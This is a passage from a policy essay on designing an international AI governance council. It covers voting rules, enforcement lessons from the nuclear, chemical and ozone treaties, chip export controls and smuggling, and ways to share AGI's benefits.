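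Reform is difficult because the states that would lose influence have to agree to it. Changing the formula behind the shares takes 85% of the votes (Boston University, 2025). Even the existing formula, strictly applied to all shares, would cut the United States' vote to 13.99% and end its veto, according to *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

Weights based on computing power would be even more lopsided. The United States has roughly 75% of the total, so it could pass any two-thirds vote alone. Christoph proposes less unequal weights for a UN body on AGI, with 100 votes for each state that has advanced AI and 50 or 25 for each of the others. Leading and middle-tier states would get additional votes, though the plan does not specify how many. Critical decisions would require two thirds of the votes, but no coalition could use more than 40%. Taken literally, this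 cap would make a two-thirds majority impossible, so it would have to apply only to permanent blocs.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol abandoned weighted voting after three years. Under the 1987 text, two thirds of the parties could tighten the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals only if they also accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption. This gave the largest users, nearly all of them rich countries, the power to block tighter limits. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority, which requires a majority of rich countries and a majority of poor ones. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) shows that they adopted the same rule for the fund that helps developing countries comply. The new rule stopped rich countries from imposing a faster timetable on poor ones and prevented poor countries from voting themselves rich countries' money.

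When the protocol already covers a chemical, tighter limits on it bind every party without another ratification. Restricting a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state can accept or refuse. The same distinction would suit an AI treaty whose compute ceiling had to fall as algorithms improved. Members could lower the ceiling by vote but would have to ratify any new kind of restriction.

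The ozone parties have tightened the limits several times, normally by consensus. The possibility of a vote helps them agree, because a country that holds out knows the others can go ahead without it. The UN climate talks have no such fallback. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, traces this to 1995, when oil exporters blocked a two-thirds voting rule on the advice of lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry. Governments also came close to agreeing on a double majority for decisions on money, but the United States and some EU countries insisted on consensus. Members have used the draft rules of procedure ever since, without the voting rule.

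Negotiators on a plastics treaty later spent two days of a five-day meeting on the same question, according to Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?*. An AI council would do better to settle its voting rule in the founding treaty, before any state knows which votes it will lose.

### Should companies and workers vote?

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency founded in 1919, gives votes to people outside government. Each member state sends four delegates to the ILO's annual conference: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Each delegate votes independently. A labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast to pass, and it binds only the countries that ratify it.

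The system gives labour standards the support of the people who have to apply them, but a dispute between the groups can stop it from working. In 1989, employers began to contest the view that an ILO convention of 1948 protects the right to strike, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87*. In 2012, employers and workers could not agree on which countries' breaches to examine, and the committee responsible could not do its work, according to *O direito de greve*.

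Eleven years of internal talks failed to settle whether the convention protects the right to strike. In 2023 the ILO's governing body sent the question to the International Court of Justice over the employers' objections, according to the Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. In May 2026 the court decided by ten votes to four that it does. Employers could delay the outcome for years but not prevent it, because they had only a quarter of the votes.

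Suppose an AI council of 60 states copied the ILO's voting system, with AI companies in place of employers and their staff in place of workers. It would have 240 votes: 120 for governments, 60 for companies and 60 for staff. A two-thirds majority would take 160 votes, so the companies would need the help of 11 governments to block a decision. This matters less in the ILO, because a state can always decline to ratify a convention. In a council whose limits took effect immediately, companies would be voting on restrictions on themselves.

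AI companies would also be an unusual electorate, because the frontier developers are a handful of companies in two countries, while nearly every country has thousands of employers. In most of the 60 states, the company delegate would represent businesses that buy AI or build smaller models. These businesses might want cheaper access to AI more than lighter regulation.

Staff at AI companies could tell the council about risks that their managers preferred not to mention. But many own shares in their employer, and few belong to a union that could choose a delegate independent of the company. Giving them a confidential way to report to the inspectors would probably be more useful than giving them a vote.

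The ILO formula has no separate place for the public, which would bear most of the risk. In Völkerrechtsblog, Huang suggests an advisory council in which affected communities, developers and governments have an equal voice. Christoph would give companies and civil society 200 votes between them, and add an advisory forum of citizens. Nobody has a natural claim to speak for the world's public, so it is easier to justify giving its representatives an advisory role than giving them votes. Companies could sit on technical committees without voting on the limits, because the council needs their knowledge there.

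### A council of 60 states

To compare the main voting rules, suppose 60 states join, five of them frontier states, and all 60 vote.

| Rule | Votes needed | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | Any 40 | Any 21 states |
| Two thirds, with a veto for frontier states | 40, with no frontier state against | Any one frontier state, or any 21 states |
| Two thirds, plus a majority in each group | 40, including at least 3 of the 5 frontier states and 28 of the other 55 | Any 3 frontier states, or any 21 states |

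Under a plain two-thirds rule, 40 of the other states could bind all five frontier states against their will. The five could leave, or refuse to join. If each had a veto, they would have less reason to leave, but any one of them could protect a reckless developer on its territory. Under the double majority, no single frontier state could block a decision, but the council could not act without support from most of the five.

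Requiring all five frontier states to support a proposal could block far more proposals than requiring only three. If each state independently had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, all five would support it only 33% of the time, but at least three would do so 94% of the time. In practice, rivals' votes are not independent, and the chance of agreement would be lower for a limit that hurt several of them at once.

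The requirement for 28 of the other 55 states is redundant under the two-thirds rule, which already requires 40 votes overall. Even if all five frontier states voted in favour, they would need 35 of the others. The 28-state requirement would give the smaller states separate protection only if the council dropped the two-thirds rule. The five could then win with 28 allies, or 33 votes in all.

A more serious problem is that there are now really only two frontier states. A majority of two is two, so a double majority would give the United States and China a veto each. A third frontier state would remove both vetoes, because any two of the three could outvote the other. The United States and China would therefore care a great deal about who else counted as a frontier state. If the treaty counted countries that are essential to making chips, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together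 outvote them both.

The United States already refuses to give international bodies authority over AI, so it is very unlikely to accept a rule that lets other countries outvote it. A realistic founding treaty might start with what amounts to two vetoes and set in advance the test for other states to join the frontier group. The vetoes would then disappear as AI spread, with no need for an amendment that the two countries could block.

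### Which rule would each view choose?

Only some of the proposals specify a voting rule. For the others, the table gives the one that best fits their aims.

| View | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence and talks | Consensus of all states, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort | Wide agreement is the main product, and a state loses little if others outvote it on a text that doesn't bind it |
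| An inspection agency | A majority on a board with seats for frontier states, and no veto | A suspected state must not be able to stop an inspection |
| A ban on superintelligence | At first, consensus between the United States and China, as in MIRI's treaty | Neither would stop its developers on terms the other could change alone |
| A joint AGI project | Votes by ownership share, as at Intelsat, plus a majority of founders for major decisions | Those who pay want control, and smaller partners want protection from the largest |
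| A body that spreads access | One vote per state, with two thirds deciding if consensus fails, as at WAICO | States that need AI far outnumber those that supply it |
| No central body | No binding votes; each government decides for itself | National authority is the point |

Several of these groups could accept the double majority as a second choice, though it isn't the obvious first choice of any. Supporters of an inspection agency would get a body that no single state could block once the frontier group had grown. Supporters of a ban would still be assured that states outside the frontier group could not rewrite the treaty without most of those inside it. Poorer countries would have a say over money if the council's funding decisions also needed separate majorities of donors and recipients, as under the Montreal Protocol. Opponents of a central body would still object to the council itself.

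### Decisions that can't wait

The IAEA's General Conference meets once a year and holds a special session only if the Board or a majority of members requests one. Tightening limits under the Montreal Protocol is slower still, because the secretariat must circulate each proposal six months before the vote, according to the text on the website of Japan's economy ministry, METI. A large hidden cluster, however, could exceed a low compute limit within days.

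International organisations usually deal with this by delegating. The IMF's governors normally meet once a year and leave most of their powers to an executive board of about two dozen directors, which usually meets several times a week. An AI council could have a similar board, perhaps of 15 members, with someone from each delegation always on call. One draft treaty to ban superintelligence gives its council 24 hours to reach consensus on changing the technical limits, after which a majority decides.

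Another way to save time is to let action go ahead unless members vote to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the executive council has 12 hours to cancel it by a three-quarters vote in which neither state takes part. If neither state sat on a 15-member board, cancelling would take 12 votes, so any four members could ensure that the inspection went ahead. Starting an inspection under an ordinary majority rule would take eight votes. But no state has ever used the chemical weapons procedure, so nobody knows how well it would work between great powers.

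Emergency powers would also give rivals a reason to raise false alarms. A government could demand an inspection to look for trade secrets, or a shutdown to delay a competitor's model. The board could limit this by making orders expire after, say, 30 days unless the full council renewed them, and by compensating developers for mistaken orders. A frontier state would probably accept a quick inspection more readily than a quick shutdown, since a mistaken inspection would do it much less harm. The board might therefore start with the power to send inspectors and demand answers within a day, while orders to switch off a data centre would need the double majority.

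## What would happen to a member that broke the rules?

Even a council that could agree to punish a violator would need a penalty that outweighed the benefits of cheating. Violators of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have usually been punished late, lightly or not at all. The ozone treaty, which used both trade restrictions and money, did better.

### When does a penalty deter?

Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, the state's expected gain from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. The state should expect to lose by cheating if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*).

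If *G* is 100 and the penalty *L* is 25, inspectors need a better than 80% chance of catching the violator. If *G* rises to 1,000 and the penalty stays the same, they need a chance of about 98%. If they could manage only 80%, the penalty would have to be more than 250.

*G* is what a state gains by breaking the rules rather than complying, so it depends on how dangerous the state thinks AI is. In the two games described earlier, a state that raced alone got 30 more than it would under mutual restraint if the risk of catastrophe was 10%, but 10 less if the risk was 50%. A government that believed the higher figure and trusted its rival to comply would need no penalty to make it comply too.

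A government that hoped for a decisive lead would be much harder to deter, partly because *G* would be large. The formula also assumes that a violator loses its prize when caught, but if inspectors catch it after it has trained the model, it can keep the model and accept the penalty. Its expected gain is then *G* − *pL*, so with *G* at 100 and *L* at 25, it gains from cheating even if detection is certain. The model might also help the violator withstand sanctions or cyberattacks, so *L* could fall as *G* rose.

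Other members also have to act on what inspectors find. If they punished only half of the breaches and let the violator keep its gain from the rest, the penalty would have to be larger than the gain to deter cheating, even if inspectors caught every breach.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single experiment. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated it had separated plutonium several times. It refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

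North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment.

North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty in January. It gave one day's notice instead of three months, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The Board took the case back to the Security Council, which again imposed no penalty. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea has tested five more bombs since.

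### Iran

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, but Iran kept installing centrifuges. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks, which became much tighter in 2012, did more than the Council's sanctions to get it to agree to a deal.

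Under the 2015 agreement, Iran cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98% and accepted closer inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was staying within the limits. The United States still left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. A state has little reason to comply if a penalty may return regardless of what it does.

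The agreement also included a procedure called snapback, which got around the Security Council veto. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over Russian and Chinese objections. But monitoring the sanctions still required an ordinary vote, and Russia and China blocked an extension of the monitoring a year later.

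By then Israel and the United States had also used force. Their strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has not since let inspectors into the bombed sites or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the missing stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for 17 months. They also don't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the strikes began.

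The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In November, Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening more strikes. The attacks damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left inspectors knowing much less about the uranium Iran already had. An attack on a data centre could have the same result if the violator had already copied its model elsewhere.

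### Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb the country. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, but it had kept undeclared weapons. In March 2017 its air force used sarin in two attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah and chlorine in a third, which hit a hospital.

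Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW team that was identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2018 the OPCW's members created their own team by a vote in which no country had a veto. In April 2020 that team reported on the attacks at Al-Lataminah. The OPCW's Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities and correct its original declaration. Syria completed none of these measures, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

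In April 2021 the members of the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights, a penalty they had never used before, as Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes. The penalty was mild. Syria could not vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office, but it could still attend meetings and submit documents, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

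The suspension did not get Syria to disclose its hidden weapons. Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government opened the sites. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions. The OPCW also had information about more than 100 sites that might be connected with chemical weapons, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared.

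The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although 19 of the 26 problems with its declaration were still unresolved. The 2021 decision had required Syria to resolve all of them, but members later agreed to take progress into account. This was a reasonable way to treat a cooperative new government. But a member that broke an AI treaty and expected similar flexibility might admit to only part of a secret programme.

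Russia has faced even less formal punishment. OPCW (2025) confirmed after a visit that grenades and soil from the front line in Ukraine contained CS, a riot-control gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare. Such a visit can identify the chemical but does not assign blame, and Russia and Ukraine accuse each other. Arms Control Today explained that the organisation cannot formally begin work on alleged use until a member files a "specific substantiated request".

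University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that in 2024 the United States announced sanctions on several Russian government bodies and companies after concluding that Russia had used CS-type agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned in prison with a frog toxin, and reported Russia to the OPCW. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reports that Russia denied the charge and argued that the convention did not cover the toxin. Days later FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that Russia had faced "no meaningful penalties" through the OPCW.

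Russia lost its elected seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023, when it got 65 votes and needed 66, according to TASS. It has lost every election since, with 56 votes in 2024, 51 in 2025 and 46 in November 2026 (the last figure is from Ukraine's UNN news agency, 2026). Losing the seat reduced Russia's influence and prestige, but Russia still belongs to the OPCW and votes at its annual conference.

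| Country | First strong evidence | First formal penalty from an international body | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Plutonium samples, 1992 | UN sanctions, October 2006 | 14 years |
| Iran | Secret enrichment plant, August 2002 | UN sanctions, December 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| Syria | Attacks on Al-Lataminah, March 2017 | Suspension of rights, April 2021 | 4 years 1 month |
| Russia | CS in samples from Ukraine, November 2024 | None | Not applicable |

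Delays like these would make an AI treaty almost useless. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips takes 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft ban, so it could do this about 50 times in four years.

The draft ban is much quicker on paper. According to MIRI's summary, a member would have five days to answer an inquiry. If the treaty's council then confirms a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. But the United States and China, the council's two initial members, could each block a finding against itself. The other would then be left with measures it could take alone, including force as a last resort.

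### How the ozone treaty did better

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer. From 1990 its members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They later banned imports of some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The treaty also included the threat of a ban on goods made using CFCs, such as electronics, but members eventually decided this was impractical. A country outside the treaty could avoid the trade restrictions by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits on CFCs.

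Richer countries also paid poorer ones to comply with the treaty. In 1990 its members agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They budgeted $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Richer countries have since contributed more than $4 billion.

The Montreal Protocol has had far better results than the weapons treaties. Its 198 parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

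Trade restrictions can change who joins a treaty, as well as punish those who stay out. In the earlier example from Barrett's theory, each of ten states could restrain itself at a cost of 2.5 and give every state a benefit of 1. Only three joined, because outsiders got the benefits without restraining themselves. Now suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.3. If there are six members, an outsider gains 6 from their restraint but loses 1.8 in trade, leaving it with 4.2. If it joins, it gains 7 and bears the cost of 2.5, leaving it with 4.5. It therefore joins, which increases the trade losses for the remaining outsiders, and eventually all ten join. With only four members, the restrictions are too weak to make joining worthwhile, so a treaty of this kind needs enough countries at the start.

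The protocol has usually treated members that break the rules less harshly. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, while donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions fell sharply without any trade penalty.

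These successes owed a lot to the availability of substitutes. Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals at a modest cost, and the largest makers of CFCs expected to sell the replacements. Cheating gave no country a decisive military advantage. *G* in the deterrence condition was therefore small, so an imperfect chance of detection and a moderate penalty were enough to deter cheating.

### Could advanced chips take the place of the trade ban?

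Advanced chips would be easier than CFCs to withhold as a means of pressure, because so few companies can make the best ones. A handful of governments could cut off supplies without waiting for the whole UN. The United States has already tried this, restricting sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

Smuggling has exposed serious gaps in the restrictions on selling chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged such smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), said that Nvidia now uses technology called Fleet Intelligence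 to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

Nobody has said publicly how many chips got through. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls this the most important question at the hearings and says Huang did not answer it. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash but later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Because Megaspeed was based in Singapore on paper, suppliers did not need an export licence. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

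Even a modest number of chips that evaded export controls could be enough to exceed a low compute ceiling. At 2025 prices, $1 billion buys about 32,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than a day but would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁷. Export controls could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations even if some chips got through, but they could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ without inspectors to look for the chips.

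The US government has begun to close some of the gaps. McGuire reports that the rule of 16 November, which limits Chinese customers' access to rented chips, also requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It is too early to tell whether the rule works.

A chip ban would also work slowly against a country that already had many chips. Suppose a violator owned a million H100s and would normally buy another million each year. If a ban cut its purchases by 90%, it would have 1.2 million after two years instead of 3 million. Even so, its original million chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. The ban would work much better against a country with only 1,000 chips, which would need 79 years to do the same work.

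The threat is weaker still if the violator is already under a ban. China cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips now, so threatening to withhold them would add little to *L*. The United States would have to start supplying them in return for compliance before it could threaten to stop. This may soon become harder, because McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year, and the act would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months.

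Supporters of strict controls could answer that China might keep the chips and break the agreement anyway. The risk would be smaller if China rented computing power in other countries, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes. An agreement could allow China to rent more as long as inspectors confirmed that it was complying. The November rule would have to change first, and China would have to believe that Washington would not cut it off for an unrelated reason, as happened when Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018.

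### Which penalty would work best?

| Penalty | Speed | Cost to those who impose it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips | Governments can stop deliveries in days, but a country with a large stock feels the effect over months or years | Lost sales, and a stronger reason for the violator to make its own chips | Any government that controls an essential supplier can weaken it |
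| UN sanctions | Five days after North Korea's test, but ten months after Iran's referral | Lost trade, and hardship for ordinary people in the violating country | Any permanent member of the Security Council |
| Suspending rights | About four years after the attacks in Syria | Very low | No single state at the OPCW |
| Military force | Hours or days after a decision | Deaths, possible war and loss of access for inspectors | Legally, any permanent member unless the attack is self-defence; in practice, a country strong enough to retaliate |

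Suspension could be much faster if the treaty made it automatic, but would still do little harm to a violator. Force could stop a project in time, but would be far more dangerous against the United States or China than against Iran. Withholding chips is the most promising of the four because it can weaken the project itself without killing anyone.

An AI treaty could make that penalty more reliable by including a snapback rule like the one in the Iran agreement. If inspectors reported a breach, members would immediately stop sending the accused state chips and renting it access to chips, and only a vote without that state could restore them. Its allies could no longer protect it just by blocking a decision. The treaty would also need a quick way to appeal false reports.

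None of this would easily restrain the United States. American companies design most of the best chips, and Taiwan, which makes them, relies on American weapons for its defence. The Taiwanese government would take an enormous risk by cutting off chip supplies to its main protector over a breach of an AI treaty.

Another source of leverage is the location of data centres. MacAskill's proposal for a joint AGI project would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States. Under a treaty without a joint project, each frontier state could likewise keep a large share of its computing power in other members' territory. If a state cheated, its hosts could switch that share off the same day, without waiting for its existing chips to become obsolete. The United States and China would have to move a great deal of equipment before the treaty took effect, and each would need to trust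 the host countries not to copy its models or shut them down in an unrelated dispute.

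## Could the body stop hoarding without becoming a monopoly?

Putting a frontier state's data centres in other countries would help those countries enforce the rules and bring them closer to computing power they now lack. A world body that wanted to spread the gains from AGI would first have to find out what companies and states were keeping to themselves. They can hoard chips, the weights of trained models, unreleased models, and income. Each calls for a different remedy, and some remedies would spread dangerous abilities.

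### How much hoarding is there?

Chips are the easiest to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

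These companies rent out many of the chips they own, so ownership is a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, though they may use a much larger share within a few years.

China has found it hard to make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

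Researchers measure how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An undated LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

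Anyone with enough chips can now run a model about as good as the best models from several months ago. This access will last only if a few developers, many of them Chinese, keep giving their models away.

The hoarding of unreleased models is the hardest to measure, because no public register records when a company starts using a new model internally. Published lags compare only released models. If a company used a model for three months before releasing it, a four-month lag would actually be seven months. This kind of hoarding could matter most as AGI approaches, because a model that speeds up a company's own research may be worth more to the company if it stays secret than if it is sold.

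Revenue is concentrated too. China's six leading AI companies bring in about 10% as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But there may be little profit to share for some time, because Epoch AI also notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Which remedy fits which kind?

| Remedy | What it would share | What a frontier state would have to accept | Would it spread dangerous abilities? |
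|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of internal models | Knowledge of unreleased models | Outsiders learn early what its companies can do | Very little, if reports leave out methods |
| Limits on compute shares | Chips | A smaller share of new chips, and stronger competitors | Yes, because more states could train frontier models |
| Guaranteed access | Use of models | It could no longer cut off other countries at will | Somewhat, though the supplier could still refuse dangerous requests |
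| Compulsory licensing | Model weights | Its companies hand over their most valuable secrets | Yes, and permanently |
| A fund | Income | Regular payments that others help to spend | Only if the money buys dangerous capabilities |
| A windfall clause | Extreme profits | Its courts enforce the companies' promises | Only if the money buys dangerous capabilities |

Disclosure is the least demanding option. A developer would tell the body when it began using a model above an agreed capability threshold, and would report the test results. The reports should probably stay confidential at first, because a race can become more dangerous when every competitor knows exactly who is ahead. Disclosure would not give anyone access to the model, but other governments would learn what capabilities they lacked.

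Rapid growth in the stock of chips would make a limit on compute shares easier to meet. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, 100 units today would become 250 in a year. The United States has 72 of the 100, so it could fall to half of the total without giving up any chips if it took 53 of the 150 new units, or about 35%. But its share of new chips would fall by about half, and the rest could go to states that wanted to join the race. The limit would also have to specify whose chips count, since an American company could own data centres built abroad.

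Guaranteed access would let governments, hospitals and companies in other countries use a model on its developer's servers at an agreed price. The developer would keep the weights and could refuse requests for help with weapons. The frontier state would promise not to cut off access without an independent review. A rule like this might have prevented the sudden loss of access to two Anthropic models in June, or at least made the US government justify it.

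Under compulsory licensing, which comes from patent law, a government can let a local company make a patented drug without the owner's consent, in return for a payment. This works because a patent describes the invention publicly. A model's weights are secret, so a licence would be worthless unless the owner also handed them over, and nobody could then get them back. In Völkerrechtsblog, Huang proposes a narrower duty to share technology when a government licenses high-risk AI that public money helped to develop. This duty would not cover most frontier models, because private investors pay for them.

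Openly shared weights already pose a danger. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Open models trail the best models in cyber abilities, so defenders have some months to find and fix flaws with a better model first. Defenders would lose that time if the best weights had to be released.

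A fund would be safer, and a windfall clause could help to fill it. For example, a company could promise to pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% on profits above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company earning $100 billion would owe nothing, while one earning $3 trillion would owe about $371 billion, or roughly $45 for every person on Earth. The promise would cost companies little today because none earns close to $3 trillion. It would be hardest to enforce once large payments were due, because the company might by then be more powerful than most governments.

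### What happened to the seabed's reserved sites

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the international seabed the "common heritage of mankind". It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining, and a public mining company called the Enterprise.

Under the convention's rule for sharing sites, a company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the company did not know which part it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly.

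The convention also required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms, and member states to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. The United States and most other industrial countries refused to join.

Twelve years later, governments changed the terms in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The Enterprise and developing countries must now try to buy technology on the open market. If they fail, the Authority may only request help from companies and their governments, at a commercial price. States no longer have to pay for the Enterprise's mine. The reserved sites remain, but if the Enterprise does not apply to use one within 15 years, the company that gave it up can apply instead, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership.

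According to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (1994), the UN Secretary-General reported that the changes appeared to have removed the obstacles to general membership. Most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate has never approved the convention or the 1994 agreement.

Nobody has earned anything from the reserved sites yet, because commercial mining has not begun. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, and more than 40 governments oppose mining for now, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Authority's council delayed the mining rules again in July 2026, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reported.

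The United States is preparing to license mining in international waters under its own law. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) describes the first exploration application certified under President Trump, which came from a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. A decision on the exploration licence and a commercial mining permit is due by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

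The same firm also owns a company, sponsored by the Pacific island state of Nauru, that explores a reserved area. A country without ships or engineers could use its reserved site only by bringing in a foreign company that had them.

A reserved share of computing power would face the same difficulty, but it would be easier to use than a patch of seabed, because a data centre can be rented out or run from anywhere. Anyone building a very large data centre could divide it into ten parts of equal value and let the world body choose one, so that the builder could not give the body only the oldest chips. A frontier state would probably accept this more readily than compulsory licensing, since in 1994 industrial countries accepted reserved sites but not forced sales of technology.

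### Vaccines and the missing annex

The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after poorer countries had waited a long time for Covid-19 vaccines. The text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025) sets a target for each participating manufacturer to offer the WHO 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them during a pandemic emergency. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

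The target is more useful than a general promise to be fair, because anyone can check whether a manufacturer has met it. It would also apply during the shortage, when access matters most. The agreement is much softer on technology. It requires governments to promote transfers only "as mutually agreed", so the owner can refuse. Members that belong to the World Trade Organization keep their existing rights under its patent rules, which allow compulsory licences.

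None of this has started. The agreement still needs an annex on how countries will share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they will get in return. Governments have been negotiating the annex since July 2025. In May 2026 they extended the talks by a year, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target date. At least 60 countries must then approve the agreement before it takes effect, The Independent reports. The United States took no part in the final talks on the main text and will not be bound by it, according to the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*.

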